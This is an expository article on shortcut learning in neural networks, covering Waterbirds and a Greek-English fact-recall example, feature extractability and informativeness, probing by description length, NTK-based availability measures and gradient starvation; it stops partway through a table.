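# Shortcut learning from easily extracted input features in neural networks

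## What a shortcut feature is

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to solve a task using an input property that is easy to detect and usually accompanies the right answer, even when a different property determines that answer. A network meant to recognise cows may detect grass instead, because most photographs of cows include grass. It then does well on ordinary photographs but fails on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects cases from image recognition, language processing, robotics and hiring software. In one, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

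### Training, features and representations

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. An input enters as numbers (the pixels of a photograph, or the tokens of a text, which are words or parts of words), passes through a series of layers, and comes out as a prediction. Training sets the parameters. For each training example a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the correct answer. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A confident correct answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The aim is to find parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples small:

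$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its correct answer. Gradient descent lowers $L$ in small steps. At each step, it computes how a slight change in each parameter would change $L$, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces it: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent. The loss depends only on the network's predictions, so two networks that give the same predictions on the training examples have the same loss, even if one relies on the cow and the other on the grass.

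A feature is a property of the input that a model can compute, such as the colour of the background, the shape of an animal or the language of a sentence. The core feature is the one that determines the right answer. A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in each layer of the network. If a model encodes a Greek sentence and its English translation almost alike (a unified representation), its later layers will do with one whatever they have learned to do with the other. If it encodes them far apart (separated representations), what the later layers have learned to do with one may not carry over to the other.

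### Two running examples

The first example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built to study reliance on backgrounds. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes: ocean or lake for a water background, bamboo or broadleaf forest for a land background. The task is to label each bird a waterbird (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. *ExMap* (2024) lists the sizes of the four resulting groups:

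| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would correctly classify 4,555 of these 4,795 images (95%) and misclassify the 240 where the bird doesn't match the background.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on this data. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the group where it did worst, called worst-group accuracy, was only 60.0%. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, the average was 93.8% and the worst group 6.7%, nearly what the background-only rule would score. Longer training narrowed the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, but the gap was still large.

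Waterbirds mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) corrected this error in *MaskTune*, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) attributes some oddly low worst-group scores on the original labels to it. The dataset is also no longer very hard for the best image models. In *$A^2$*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) fitted a simple linear classifier on top of DINOv2, a family of networks trained on unlabelled photographs, without changing the networks themselves. Worst-group accuracy was 92.8% with the largest version and 72.7% with the smallest. Waterbirds remains useful mainly because researchers know exactly which feature is the shortcut.

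*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) provides the second example. Suppose a language model is trained to predict the next token in texts that include a Greek sentence saying that a certain person was born in Athens, but no English sentence about that person. The model answers correctly when asked in Greek where the person was born, but may name another city when asked in English. The easy feature here is the language of the input, which the model can recognize as Greek from the first letter.

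### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

Developers normally shuffle their data, train on part of it and measure accuracy on the rest. The training and test examples are then independent draws from the same distribution (i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed). This procedure catches a network that has only memorised its training examples, but it doesn't catch one that relies on a shortcut, because the regularity behind the shortcut also holds in the test data.

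Geirhos and colleagues show this with the toy problem of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. At least three rules therefore work: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. All three pass an i.i.d. test, so the test cannot show which one a network has learned. A small fully connected network used position. Its accuracy fell to chance on new pictures that broke the link between shape and position. Such a test, on data where the training correlations no longer hold, is called an out-of-distribution test.

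Of the rules a network could implement, some fit the training data, some of those also pass an i.i.d. test, and some of those still work when conditions change. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails the out-of-distribution test. Similarly, a shortcut feature is one that helps on i.i.d. data but fails when conditions change. Both definitions depend on someone having decided what the task is. For example, humans sort stars from moons by shape, but the pictures alone do not establish that shape is the right criterion.

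Unlike the toy problem, Waterbirds has counterexamples in its training set, 240 in total. ResNet50 classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but still misclassified many new images from the worst group, presumably because it had memorised the counterexamples individually. Average accuracy barely reflects these errors. Sagawa and colleagues tested on a balanced set of images, then weighted the four groups by their share of the training data to get the average that an i.i.d. test would give. Waterbirds on land have a weight of about 1.2%, so if they are the worst group, a 40% error rate on them lowers the average by about half a percentage point.

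Sometimes a model needs the shortcut to get the best possible score on i.i.d. data, as *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains. The paper cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried a doctor's judgement, which may have rested on information missing from the photograph, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. In other cases the core feature is enough for a top score, but the training loss doesn't favour it over the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks identical except for the random seed could match each other on i.i.d. data and behave quite differently on specially designed tests. Waterbirds is closer to this second situation, because the bird alone determines the label. The preference for the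 background must then come from how networks learn. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues point to the usual explanation, which is that the training procedure favours simple solutions among those with nearly equal loss.

In the Greek example, a random split fails simply because a test set from the same source pairs each fact only with the languages in which it already appears. The test set would contain no English question about a person who appears only in the Greek text.

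### "Spurious" and "shortcut"

Many papers use "spurious feature" or "spurious correlation" for what others call a shortcut. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) consider the terms largely synonymous, with a difference of emphasis. "Spurious" often refers to a feature that entered the data unintentionally because the dataset was badly constructed, while "shortcut" refers to a feature that a model readily comes to rely on. A feature can be spurious without being a shortcut, such as a faint correlation in an obscure corner of the image that no network ever uses.

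*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from accidents of sampling. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water, so even careful sampling would not remove that correlation. A photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the pictures of waterbirds, by contrast, is a correlation introduced by sampling. On the paper's account, a spurious correlation is a fact about data, and a shortcut arises only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Which correlations count as spurious depends on the task. If the aim were to classify habitats, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the spurious one.

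In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 65 papers closely and found that very few defined the term causally. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task or did not generalise, because a human would not have used it, or because using it could do harm.

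Shortcut features also lack an agreed formal definition, as Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) point out in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. Their own definition compares two features, such as the bird and the background in an image, using two sets of image pairs. In the first set, the birds are of the same type and the backgrounds differ. In the second, the birds are of different types and the backgrounds match. The model's score on each set is how often it gives both images the same label, minus how often they truly have the same label. A model that uses only the background scores −1 on the first set and +1 on the second. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the second score and the first, which is 1 for this model. For a model that uses only the bird, both scores and the bias are 0.

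This is a neat way to measure reliance, but the formula leaves out how easy a feature is to learn, which Li and colleagues name as one of the two marks of a shortcut. They also prove that, wherever a core feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut feature relative to it. That makes the definition seem too broad, since almost any pattern of mistakes then qualifies. An explanation of why networks rely on the background, and not on one of the many other things that correlate with the label, has to include ease of learning.

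### Extractability and informativeness

Two properties of a feature, its informativeness and its extractability, explain most shortcut learning. Informativeness is how much knowing the feature helps to predict the answer in the training data. Extractability is how easily a model can compute the feature from the input. These terms are from Blum and colleagues. Hermann and colleagues call the two properties predictivity and availability, and other papers use "complexity" to mean low extractability. Hermann and colleagues point out that the "strength" of a feature, a term from earlier theoretical work, mixes the two.

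For a task with two classes, Hermann and colleagues measure a feature's informativeness as the probability that the feature alone gives the right label. The background in Waterbirds has an informativeness of 0.95, which is 18 percentage points above the 77% accuracy of always answering "landbird". The bird itself has an informativeness of 1.0 if the labels are correct, so a learner that selected features by informativeness alone would use the bird.

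In the Greek example, the answer is one city among many, and detecting the language lowers the loss. Suppose Athens is the birthplace in a quarter of Greek sentences about births and in one English sentence in a thousand, with equal amounts of text in both languages. A model that uses no information about the person or the language gives Athens a probability of about one in eight, for a loss of 2.08 whenever Athens is correct. Once the model detects that the sentence is Greek, it can raise the probability to one in four and reduce the loss to 1.39, still without using any information about the person.

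Extractability is harder to define. Hermann and colleagues introduce availability as whatever makes a model use a feature more than its informativeness would justify. They varied how well the background predicted the bird and compared a trained network with a statistically optimal classifier. The network relied on the background far more than the classifier did, so they concluded that the background was more available than the bird. On its own, this explanation would be circular, because the only evidence that the background is available is the reliance that availability is meant to explain. They avoided this circularity by changing the images directly. When they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took away the background's colour, accuracy rose on images where bird and background disagreed.

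### Using the wrong feature and failing to share

A network that classifies a pelican in a bamboo forest as a "landbird" has wrongly used the background instead of the bird.

The language model has not substituted the language for the fact. If it answered from the language alone, it would give the same city for everyone it had read about in Greek. Blum and colleagues trained small models on artificial languages and found that recall in the language of training was always above 99%, so the models did tell people apart. Recall of the same kind of fact in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training data. At the low end, a model could not recall much of what it had learned in one language when tested in the other, which is called compartmentalisation.

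Waterbirds could in principle produce the same failure. A network could have two separate, accurate bird recognisers, one that works in forests and one that works on lakes. If it learns a new species only from images taken on lakes, it will not recognise that species in a forest. The network uses the background only to select a recogniser, never as a substitute for the bird.

Both failures fit the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, because in both the model passes an i.i.d. test but fails when conditions change. They need different tests. To check whether a model uses the wrong feature, one gives it inputs where the easy feature and the core feature imply different answers and sees which it follows. To check whether it fails to share what it learns across values of the easy feature, one teaches it something under one value and asks for it under another. Input language is a case of failing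 to share, even though language may start out as an ordinary hint about which cities are likely.

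## What makes a feature easy to extract

An easy feature does not necessarily carry more information than a hard one. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune et al., 2024) illustrates this with encryption. An encrypted photograph still determines every pixel of the original, but it would be much harder for a network to learn from. The two differ in the computation needed to get from the input to the feature. A network has to learn that computation by gradient descent, so how easy a feature is to extract depends on the network as well as on the input.

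### Properties of an easy feature

The most obvious factor is a feature's size. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background usually covers more pixels than the bird. A feature can also be large in that its values vary over a wide range, which makes it easier to learn. If a network multiplies an input $x$ by a weight $w$, a gradient step changes $w$ in proportion to $x$, and that change affects the output in proportion to $x$ again. An input ten times as large therefore changes the output a hundred times as much per step.

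Repeating a number in the input has the same effect as making it larger. If an input contains $k$ copies of a number, the $k$ weights attached to them change together, so the copies act like a single number $\sqrt{k}$ times as large. Hermann and colleagues therefore treat size and repetition as one property, which they call amplification. They cite an experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues on images whose texture matched one class and whose shape matched another. The texture also filled the background, and as the background was faded, the networks increasingly classified by shape.

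In text, an extreme form of repetition is a feature that is present in every token. Almost any token of a Greek sentence reveals the language, while a person's name takes up only a few tokens. A model can therefore detect the language from almost any position, without first finding the right word. The evidence that this repetition makes a feature easier to extract is largely an analogy with repeated features in images and artificial data, although Blum and colleagues also varied how easily a model could recognise the language by changing how they split text into tokens.

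A feature is also easier to extract if it is linear in the input, meaning that it can be computed as a weighted sum of the input numbers. Average brightness, for example, is linear in the pixels. A standard nonlinear example is parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. If the bits are random, knowing any one of them doesn't help predict the parity. Hermann and colleagues report that Hermann and Lampinen earlier found networks that relied on a linear feature even when a nonlinear one predicted the label better.

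Finally, some features take fewer processing steps than others. Fel and colleagues measured this in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They extracted 10,000 features from near the end of the network and checked how well a linear classifier could recover each one from earlier layers. A feature $z$ has complexity

$$K(z,x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_\ell(z)$$

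where $I_\ell(z)$ is the information about $z$ that the linear classifier can get from layer $\ell$. A feature that is readable from the first layers onwards scores low. Colours (sky, grass), lines and watermarks were simple. Ears were complex, and whiskers and insect legs more complex still. The complex features also tended to become readable later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5, so the link is real but loose.

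No agreed formal definition of "simple" covers all of this. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) lists candidates, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes, low frequency, the number of parameters a model needs to learn the feature, and the length of the shortest program that computes it. Paren expects these to agree fairly well outside specially constructed cases, which seems plausible, but Paren doesn't test it.

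### Two features of known difficulty

Natural images mix these properties. A background is large, repetitive and often recognisable by colour, so it's hard to tell which property a network responds to. Hermann and colleagues therefore generated data in which they could set each feature's informativeness and extractability separately.

Each example has a class $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and two hidden numbers: $z_s$, the potential shortcut feature, and $z_c$, the core feature. They are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre depends on the class:

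$$\begin{bmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{bmatrix} \Big|\; y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left(\begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1 \end{bmatrix}\right)$$

The sign of each number can be used to guess the class. The further the mean $\mu$ is from zero, the more often the guess is right. A mean of 1 gives an informativeness of about 0.84, and a mean of 1.5 gives about 0.93.

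The network never sees $z_s$ and $z_c$ directly. It sees a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1, and the amplification factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how large each feature appears. The recipe can also make a feature harder by nesting it. Before adding the two parts together, it passes one of them through a random network with $\eta$ layers. The feature is still there, but recovering it means undoing all $\eta$ layers.

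Because the two features are noisy and correlated, even an ideal classifier may use both, so some reliance on $z_s$ is legitimate. To find the excess, the researchers presented each trained network with a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ and recorded its decisions $\hat{y}$, coded as 0 or 1. They then computed

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right)$$

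A classifier that uses only the shortcut scores $+1$, one that uses only the core feature scores $-1$, and one that uses both equally scores 0. The shortcut bias is the difference from the statistically optimal classifier, which for this kind of data is a simple linear rule:

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

In the main experiments, the core feature had an informativeness of 0.9, the correlation $\sigma_{sc}$ was 0.6 and there were 3,200 training examples. The standard network had eight layers of 128 units with ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. When both features were equally informative, the networks relied on the more amplified one, and with enough amplification they relied on it even when it was less informative. This pattern also held with correlations of 0.4 and 0.8. One illustrated network had a shortcut bias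 of 0.53.

Deeper networks had a larger bias when the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature and the shortcut's informativeness was 0.85. Networks without a nonlinear activation function showed relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer with a ReLU or tanh activation function was enough to produce a bias. When both features were equally amplified, networks favoured the one that had not been nested (passed through extra layers), as expected.

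Natural data may not contain differences as large as a 64-fold amplification. The image experiments use much smaller ratios.

### Object size, backgrounds and smiles

For the first of these, Hermann and colleagues made pictures that each showed a circle and a square at random positions, with the colour of each shape encoding one of the two hidden numbers. The circle was the shortcut and the square was the core feature. They varied the circle's area from one to five times a base size of 400 pixels, in images of 224 by 224 pixels, and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50.

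When the two shapes were equally informative, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times the base size, the network was biased towards it even when its colour was less informative than the square's. Both features are the colour of a plain shape and neither is complicated to compute, so the difference was due to size alone.

The same paper found that the network relied too much on the background in Waterbirds, compared with an optimal classifier. It made a similar comparison on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labeled for various attributes. The network had to predict the label "attractive", and "smiling" was the other feature. Attractiveness was the core feature only because the experiment made it the target. As the researchers made smiling more informative, the network became much more accurate on portraits where the two features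 agreed and much less accurate where they disagreed, while the optimal classifier's accuracy changed far less.

On Waterbirds, adding noise to the background or filtering out its fine detail made networks rely more on the bird, as did enlarging the bird. The researchers trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change. They also retrained only the last layer of a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet. This network also responded to changes in the background, though pretraining helped.

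### What the theory proves

Hermann and colleagues also analyse the two-feature problem mathematically, using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one input affects the network's output for another. If adjusting the parameters slightly to raise the output for one photograph also raises it a lot for another, the kernel value for the pair is high. Two photographs of birds on similar lakes might have a high value simply because the lakes match.

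The kernel is useful because it barely changes during training in a very wide network. Kernel regression then approximates the trained network. This method predicts the answer for a new input from the training answers, using the kernel to measure similarity between inputs. A kernel has eigenfunctions, which are basic patterns of output across all inputs. Each has an eigenvalue, which governs how fast training fits that pattern.

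The proofs cover two-layer networks. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the amplification of the two features, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ their means. The researchers define the sensitivity to each feature, $\zeta_1$ or $\zeta_2$, by rescaling that feature slightly in the formula for the network's predictions. They use a derivative to measure how far the predictions depart from the original ones, ignoring any overall change of scale.

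A linear network's kernel has a single relevant eigenfunction. Rescaling a feature can stretch this eigenfunction without changing its shape, so both sensitivities are zero at any amplification. The paper concludes that linear networks have no bias towards the more available feature.

A ReLU network has two relevant eigenfunctions, and rescaling a feature changes the mix. The two sensitivities are still equal for the first eight derivatives. They first differ at the ninth:

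$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = 5670\,\frac{(d_1 d_2)^8}{(d_1^2 + d_2^2)^9}\,(d_1^2 - d_2^2)$$

where $d_1 = a_1\mu_1$ and $d_2 = a_2\mu_2$, the amplification of each feature times its mean. Everything outside the last bracket is positive, so the bracket decides which feature the network leans towards. If $d_1$ is larger it leans towards feature 1, and if $d_2$ is larger, towards feature 2.

Suppose feature 1 has an amplification of 2 and a mean of 1, and feature 2 has an amplification of 1. The outcome then depends on the mean of feature 2:

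| Mean of feature 2 | Informativeness of feature 1 | Informativeness of feature 2 | $d_1^2$ | $d_2^2$ | Network leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 4 | 2.25 | feature 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 4 | 6.25 | feature 2 |

In the first row, the network relies more on the less informative feature because that feature is twice as large. Its reliance shifts to the other feature when the mean of feature 2 reaches 2, at an informativeness of about 0.98. If both features are equally informative, the network always relies more on the more amplified one.

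The result for ReLU networks is approximate because the researchers replaced the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic one and assumed that examples of the same class hardly vary. They checked both approximations by fitting the actual ReLU kernel to 50 simulated examples and found the same pattern, but these examples still varied very little, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The informativeness values in the table assume a standard deviation of 1, and as the variation shrinks towards zero, either feature alone separates the classes almost perfectly. So the rule is probably best read as a comparison of distances, in which the network favours the feature that puts the two classes further apart in the input. It predicts only the direction of the bias, because the size is hard to judge from a difference at the ninth derivative.

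Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the small-variation assumption "somewhat risky" because real examples are widely scattered. In their own analysis, a linear network gives more weight to the feature shared by the largest group of training examples, but only if the examples within groups vary. This is compatible with the theorem on linear networks. The theorem concerns how large a feature is in the input, while the size of a group affects how often a feature agrees with the label, and so how informative it is.

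### Measuring extractability with a probe

Researchers control a feature's amplification only in artificial data, so for other data they have to measure extractability. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from a network's representations, while leaving the network unchanged. High accuracy shows that the representations contain the feature, but not that the feature is easy to extract, because a large enough probe with enough data can learn almost anything.

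In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They also used Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The tags follow no pattern, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was 93.7% accurate on parts of speech and 96.3% accurate on the random tags, so judged by accuracy, the random tags would be easier to extract.

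Description length takes the cost of learning into account. Imagine that Alice knows all the inputs and their labels, Bob knows only the inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The online code, one of two methods in the paper, works like this:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the design of a probe, its random seed and how to train it.
2. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any help from a probe. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
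3. Alice and Bob each train the probe on the labels sent so far. They follow the same procedure from the same seed, so they end up with identical probes and Alice never has to send hers.
4. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block of labels. If the probe gave the correct label a probability of $p$, that label costs $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is 1 bit for $p = 0.5$ and about 0.015 bits for $p = 0.99$.
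5. They train a new probe on everything sent so far and continue, with blocks that end at 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and so on up to 100% of the data.

If the blocks end at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2\frac{1}{p_i(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $p_i(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples gives to the correct label of example $j$.

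Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, in blocks that end at 100, 500 and 1,000. For an easy feature, a probe trained on 100 labels gives every correct answer a probability of 0.99. The first block takes 100 bits to encode and the other 900 labels take about 13, for a total of 113. For a hard feature, the probe is still at chance after 100 labels and reaches 0.99 only after 500, so the total is 500 bits plus about 7. Both probes finish equally accurate, but the labels for the hard feature take more than four times as many bits.

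With ELMo's lowest layer, sending the part-of-speech tags took 173 kilobits and sending the random tags took 302. Sending either set without a probe would have taken about 5,100 kilobits. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the designs, while ranking them by description length never did. Their other method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe itself, and gave similar figures of 163 and 267 kilobits. It also removes units that the probe doesn't need. The second and third layers of the probe kept 33 and 49 units for parts of speech, compared with 214 and 137 for the random tags.

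The same method distinguishes a trained network from a largely random one. When the researchers randomised every layer of ELMo above the lowest, accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits.

To apply this to shortcut features, one would use pixels or tokens as the inputs and the feature as the label. A probe that distinguishes Greek from English would need only a few sentences, because the alphabets differ, so the code would be very short. A probe for the type of bird would need far more images than one for the background colour.

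Description length is also a flawed measure, because its rankings can depend on how much data the probe gets. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show this in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* with an example where the correct answer is the parity of an unknown selection of $d$ input bits. One representation contains only the answer, with occasional errors, and the other contains the raw bits. With few examples, the noisy answer is better because a probe can use it directly. With many more than $d$ examples, the raw bits are better because the exact rule can be found by solving linear equations. The noisy answer closely resembles a shortcut feature, and the parity rule a core feature.

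Whitney and colleagues found such reversals on real data too. They also point out that the code length varies with the order of the examples, especially in small datasets. Their alternative, surplus description length, adds up only the loss above a fixed target. The result does not depend on the size of the dataset, but researchers still have to choose the target.

### Can extractability be measured before training?

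A feature's extractability can explain why a network relies on it only if researchers can determine that extractability without looking at what the network relies on. This is straightforward in artificial data, where Hermann and colleagues set amplification and nesting before training and then observed the network's bias.

Paren did something similar with parity features. The length of the bit string determines how hard each feature is to learn, and random errors in the labels determine how informative it is. Longer strings were harder to learn, both for a plain multilayer network and for a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The transformer was less affected by noise but more affected by string length. It also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not fully explain the difference. Either way, a feature's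 extractability varies between networks. In a test with two competing features, both networks learned to use the more informative one once they had at least 80,000 training examples, so networks don't always rely on the easier feature.

For natural images, Lim and colleagues propose a measure based on the neural tangent kernel. Let $g$ be a list of labels for a set of images, for instance $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land, and let $K$ be the table of kernel values for every pair of images. The availability of the labelling is

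$$A(K,g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F}$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the overall size of the table. The value is high if images that share a label are also images that the network's kernel treats as similar. As a check, they put a patch in the corner of images of handwritten digits and enlarged it from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels. Its availability rose.

In principle, availability can be computed for an untrained network, but the tests on natural images relied partly on trained ones. To choose the shortcut labelling for Waterbirds, the researchers looked at the predictions of trained networks, which mostly answered "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water. This labelling did have higher availability than the true labels, but choosing it this way brings back some of the circularity. The differences were also small, averaging 0.015 over five runs with the usual cross-entropy loss (reported spread 0.045)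 and 0.018 with squared error (spread 0.008). Availability also varied with informativeness, and was higher for a labelling that agreed more often with the true labels.

The measure failed in one case, when Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds. Labels based only on the background had lower availability than the true labels, yet the network's predictions on test images matched the background labels more closely. They attribute this to the network first learning to predict "landbird" for every image, which is correct for most of the training images. The true labels are more similar to that constant prediction than the background labels are, so they had higher availability.

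The complexity measure of Fel and colleagues can't be used before training, because it requires the layers of a trained network. Some features may also look simple by this measure because the network relies on them. The features that mattered most to the network's decisions were not especially simple after the first pass through the data, but they were by the end of training, partly because the network had come to compute them in earlier layers.

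The best evidence for the kernel measure comes from changing the network while keeping the images the same. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats on photographs where most of the cats were dark and most of the dogs light. When the network was trained from scratch, the shortcut labelling had higher availability than the true labels, and the predictions followed the shortcut. When it had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats, the true labels had higher availability and the predictions followed them. Extractability therefore has to be measured on the network that is about to be trained, including any pretraining.

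## How the feature learned first slows the learning of others

A network usually learns an easy feature early in training. This often slows its learning of harder features, because the examples it already gets right using the easy feature stop contributing much to training. But a harder feature can also be learned late simply because it is slow to learn by itself.

### Strong patterns come first

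A deep linear network has several layers but no activation function, so it can only compute weighted sums of its inputs. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used one to model how children learn categories. The network receives a code for an item and predicts the item's properties. In a small example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Only the two animals can move. Each item also has its own property: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

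Singular value decomposition breaks this table of items and properties into independent distinctions. One separates animals from plants, another separates the bird from the fish, and a third separates the tree from the flower. Each distinction has a strength $s$, which is larger when the distinction explains more of the data. The distinction between animals and plants is stronger than the one between the bird and the fish.

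Let $a$ be how much of a distinction the network has learned. It starts near zero and ends at $s$. With two layers of weights and squared error as the loss, it grows according to

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets the time scale. The factor $s-a$ is the error that remains. The factor $a$ appears because the two layers multiply each other: the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weights in the other, so while both are small, both barely change. Learning is slow at first, then sudden, then levels off. From a small starting value $\epsilon$, the network comes within $\epsilon$ of the final value after a time of about

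$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a distinction of strength 3 takes about $2.7\tau$ to learn and one of strength 1 takes about $6.9\tau$. In a network with a single layer of weights, the learning time is $\tau\ln(s/\epsilon)$, which gives $8.0\tau$ and $6.9\tau$, so the network learns both at nearly the same time.

Deep networks trained on a larger set of animals and plants first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. They also made temporary mistakes. A network that has learned that a salmon is an animal, but not yet how fish differ from birds, partly predicts that salmon can fly, and this prediction rises before it fades. Saxe and colleagues prove that single-layer networks never make such temporary mistakes.

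This theory explains the order of learning without assuming that learning one distinction slows the learning of another. The equation for each distinction contains no term for any other, so learning to tell animals from plants early does not delay learning to tell birds from fish. This independence requires uncorrelated inputs, which Saxe and colleagues assume, but a shortcut feature is correlated with the core feature in the training data.

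### Gradient starvation

With correlated features, the two compete for the same training signal. Take a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a network with output $f(x)$. The margin of an example is $m = y f(x)$, which is positive if the network classifies the example correctly and large if it does so confidently. The cross-entropy loss is $\ell = \ln(1+e^{-m})$, and the downhill direction for a parameter $\theta_j$ is

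$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+e^{m_i}}\; y_i\,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

The fraction $1/(1+e^{m_i})$ is the weight of example $i$ in the gradient, and it equals one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. At the start of training, the margin is about 0 and the weight is about 0.5. Once the easy feature has raised the margin to 3, the weight is about 0.05. The same weight applies to every parameter, including those that would detect the harder feature, so the harder feature now gets about a tenth of its original signal from this example. This effect is called gradient starvation.

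Counterexamples preserve some of the signal for features the network has not yet learned. Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds has learned only the background and has a margin of 3 on the 4,555 images where bird and background match. This margin corresponds to a probability of 95%, which is how often the background predicts the bird correctly. Each matching image then has a weight of about 0.05, while each of the 240 other images has a margin of −3 and a weight of about 0.95. The weights add up to about 445, compared with 2,398 at the start, so the signal for the bird has fallen to about a fifth. Just over half of the remaining total comes from the 240 mismatched images. The network can also lower the loss on so few images by memorising them, which reduces the remaining signal without teaching the network much about birds.

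Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term. They analysed a small ReLU network in which every example of a class contains one feature and only some contain a second. Neither feature ever appears in the other class, so both are perfectly reliable evidence. They stopped training when the network reached a set confidence on examples with only the common feature, and worked out the highest confidence it could then have on an input with only the rarer one:

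| Share of the class with the rarer feature | Limit at 99% confidence on the common feature | Limit at 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

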